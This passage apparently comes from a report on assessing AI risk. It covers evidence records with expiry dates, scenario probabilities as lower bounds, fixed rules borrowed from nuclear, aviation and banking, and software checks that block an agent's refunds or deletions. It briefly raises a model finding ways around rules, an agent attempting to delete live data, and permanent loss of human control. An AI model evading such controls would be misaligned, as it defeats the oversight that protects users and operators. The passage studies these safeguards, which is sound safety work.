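In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes replacing an overall risk score with a record of the evidence for each claim about a system, such as "the agent cannot issue a refund above the limit". Each record has an expiry date. Fixed rules then determine whether the system may run, and an unresolved claim never counts as safe. This avoids invented precision, but nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

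Much of the disagreement depends on how the estimate will be used. Several workshop participants thought that current scenario models give something like a lower bound on risk, because they leave scenarios out. Suppose a regulator's limit is 1% and a model covers ten scenarios. If their combined probability is 3%, the regulator has good grounds to refuse approval, provided the ten estimates are sound, because including the missing scenarios can't lower the total. If it is 0.3%, the regulator has no comparable grounds to approve, because the missing scenarios could easily add another 1%. To justify approval, the analyst would need to add a credible allowance for the missing scenarios.

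Comparing safeguards requires less accuracy than predicting damage. Participants suggested building several risk models on different assumptions. If two models differ tenfold in the damage they predict but the same safeguard performs best in both, developers can choose it without knowing which prediction is closer. Researchers can also test individual steps in a risk model, for example by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI model's help.

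### Fixed rules alongside probabilities

Other industries don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues compared five and found that each combines them with fixed requirements, in different proportions.

| Industry | Fixed requirement or score | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plants must withstand a set list of severe accidents, even if another safety system fails | Frequency of core damage |
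| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Likelihood of other hazards |
| Banking | Banks must survive a severe recession that the regulator specifies | Chance of losses above a set limit |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score a software flaw's severity, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Expected losses in money |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must supply verifiable evidence that the hull is watertight | Only for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

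The Navy's submarine safety programme is the strictest. It does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues want a similar mixture for AI and argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. No rule in the table achieves that. The take-off rule, for example, ensures that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, but aircraft still crash for other reasons. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed rules are hard to apply to an AI model. Engineers can't list every accident the model must withstand, the model may find ways around a rule, and some disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control, can't be tested directly.

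Rules are easier to apply to the software around the model. Srivastava gives the example of a server that rejects any refund above a limit, whatever the model writes. Developers can test such a check without understanding the model. Suppose half of the dangerous actions in the example deployment would delete live data, and the developers block the agent from deleting it. The expected number of failures falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the lifetime bound falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If the block works, the new bound holds even if the agent tries to delete live data a hundred times as often as the developers assumed. For the other half, the developers still need to estimate how often the agent attempts the actions and how often both safeguards miss them.
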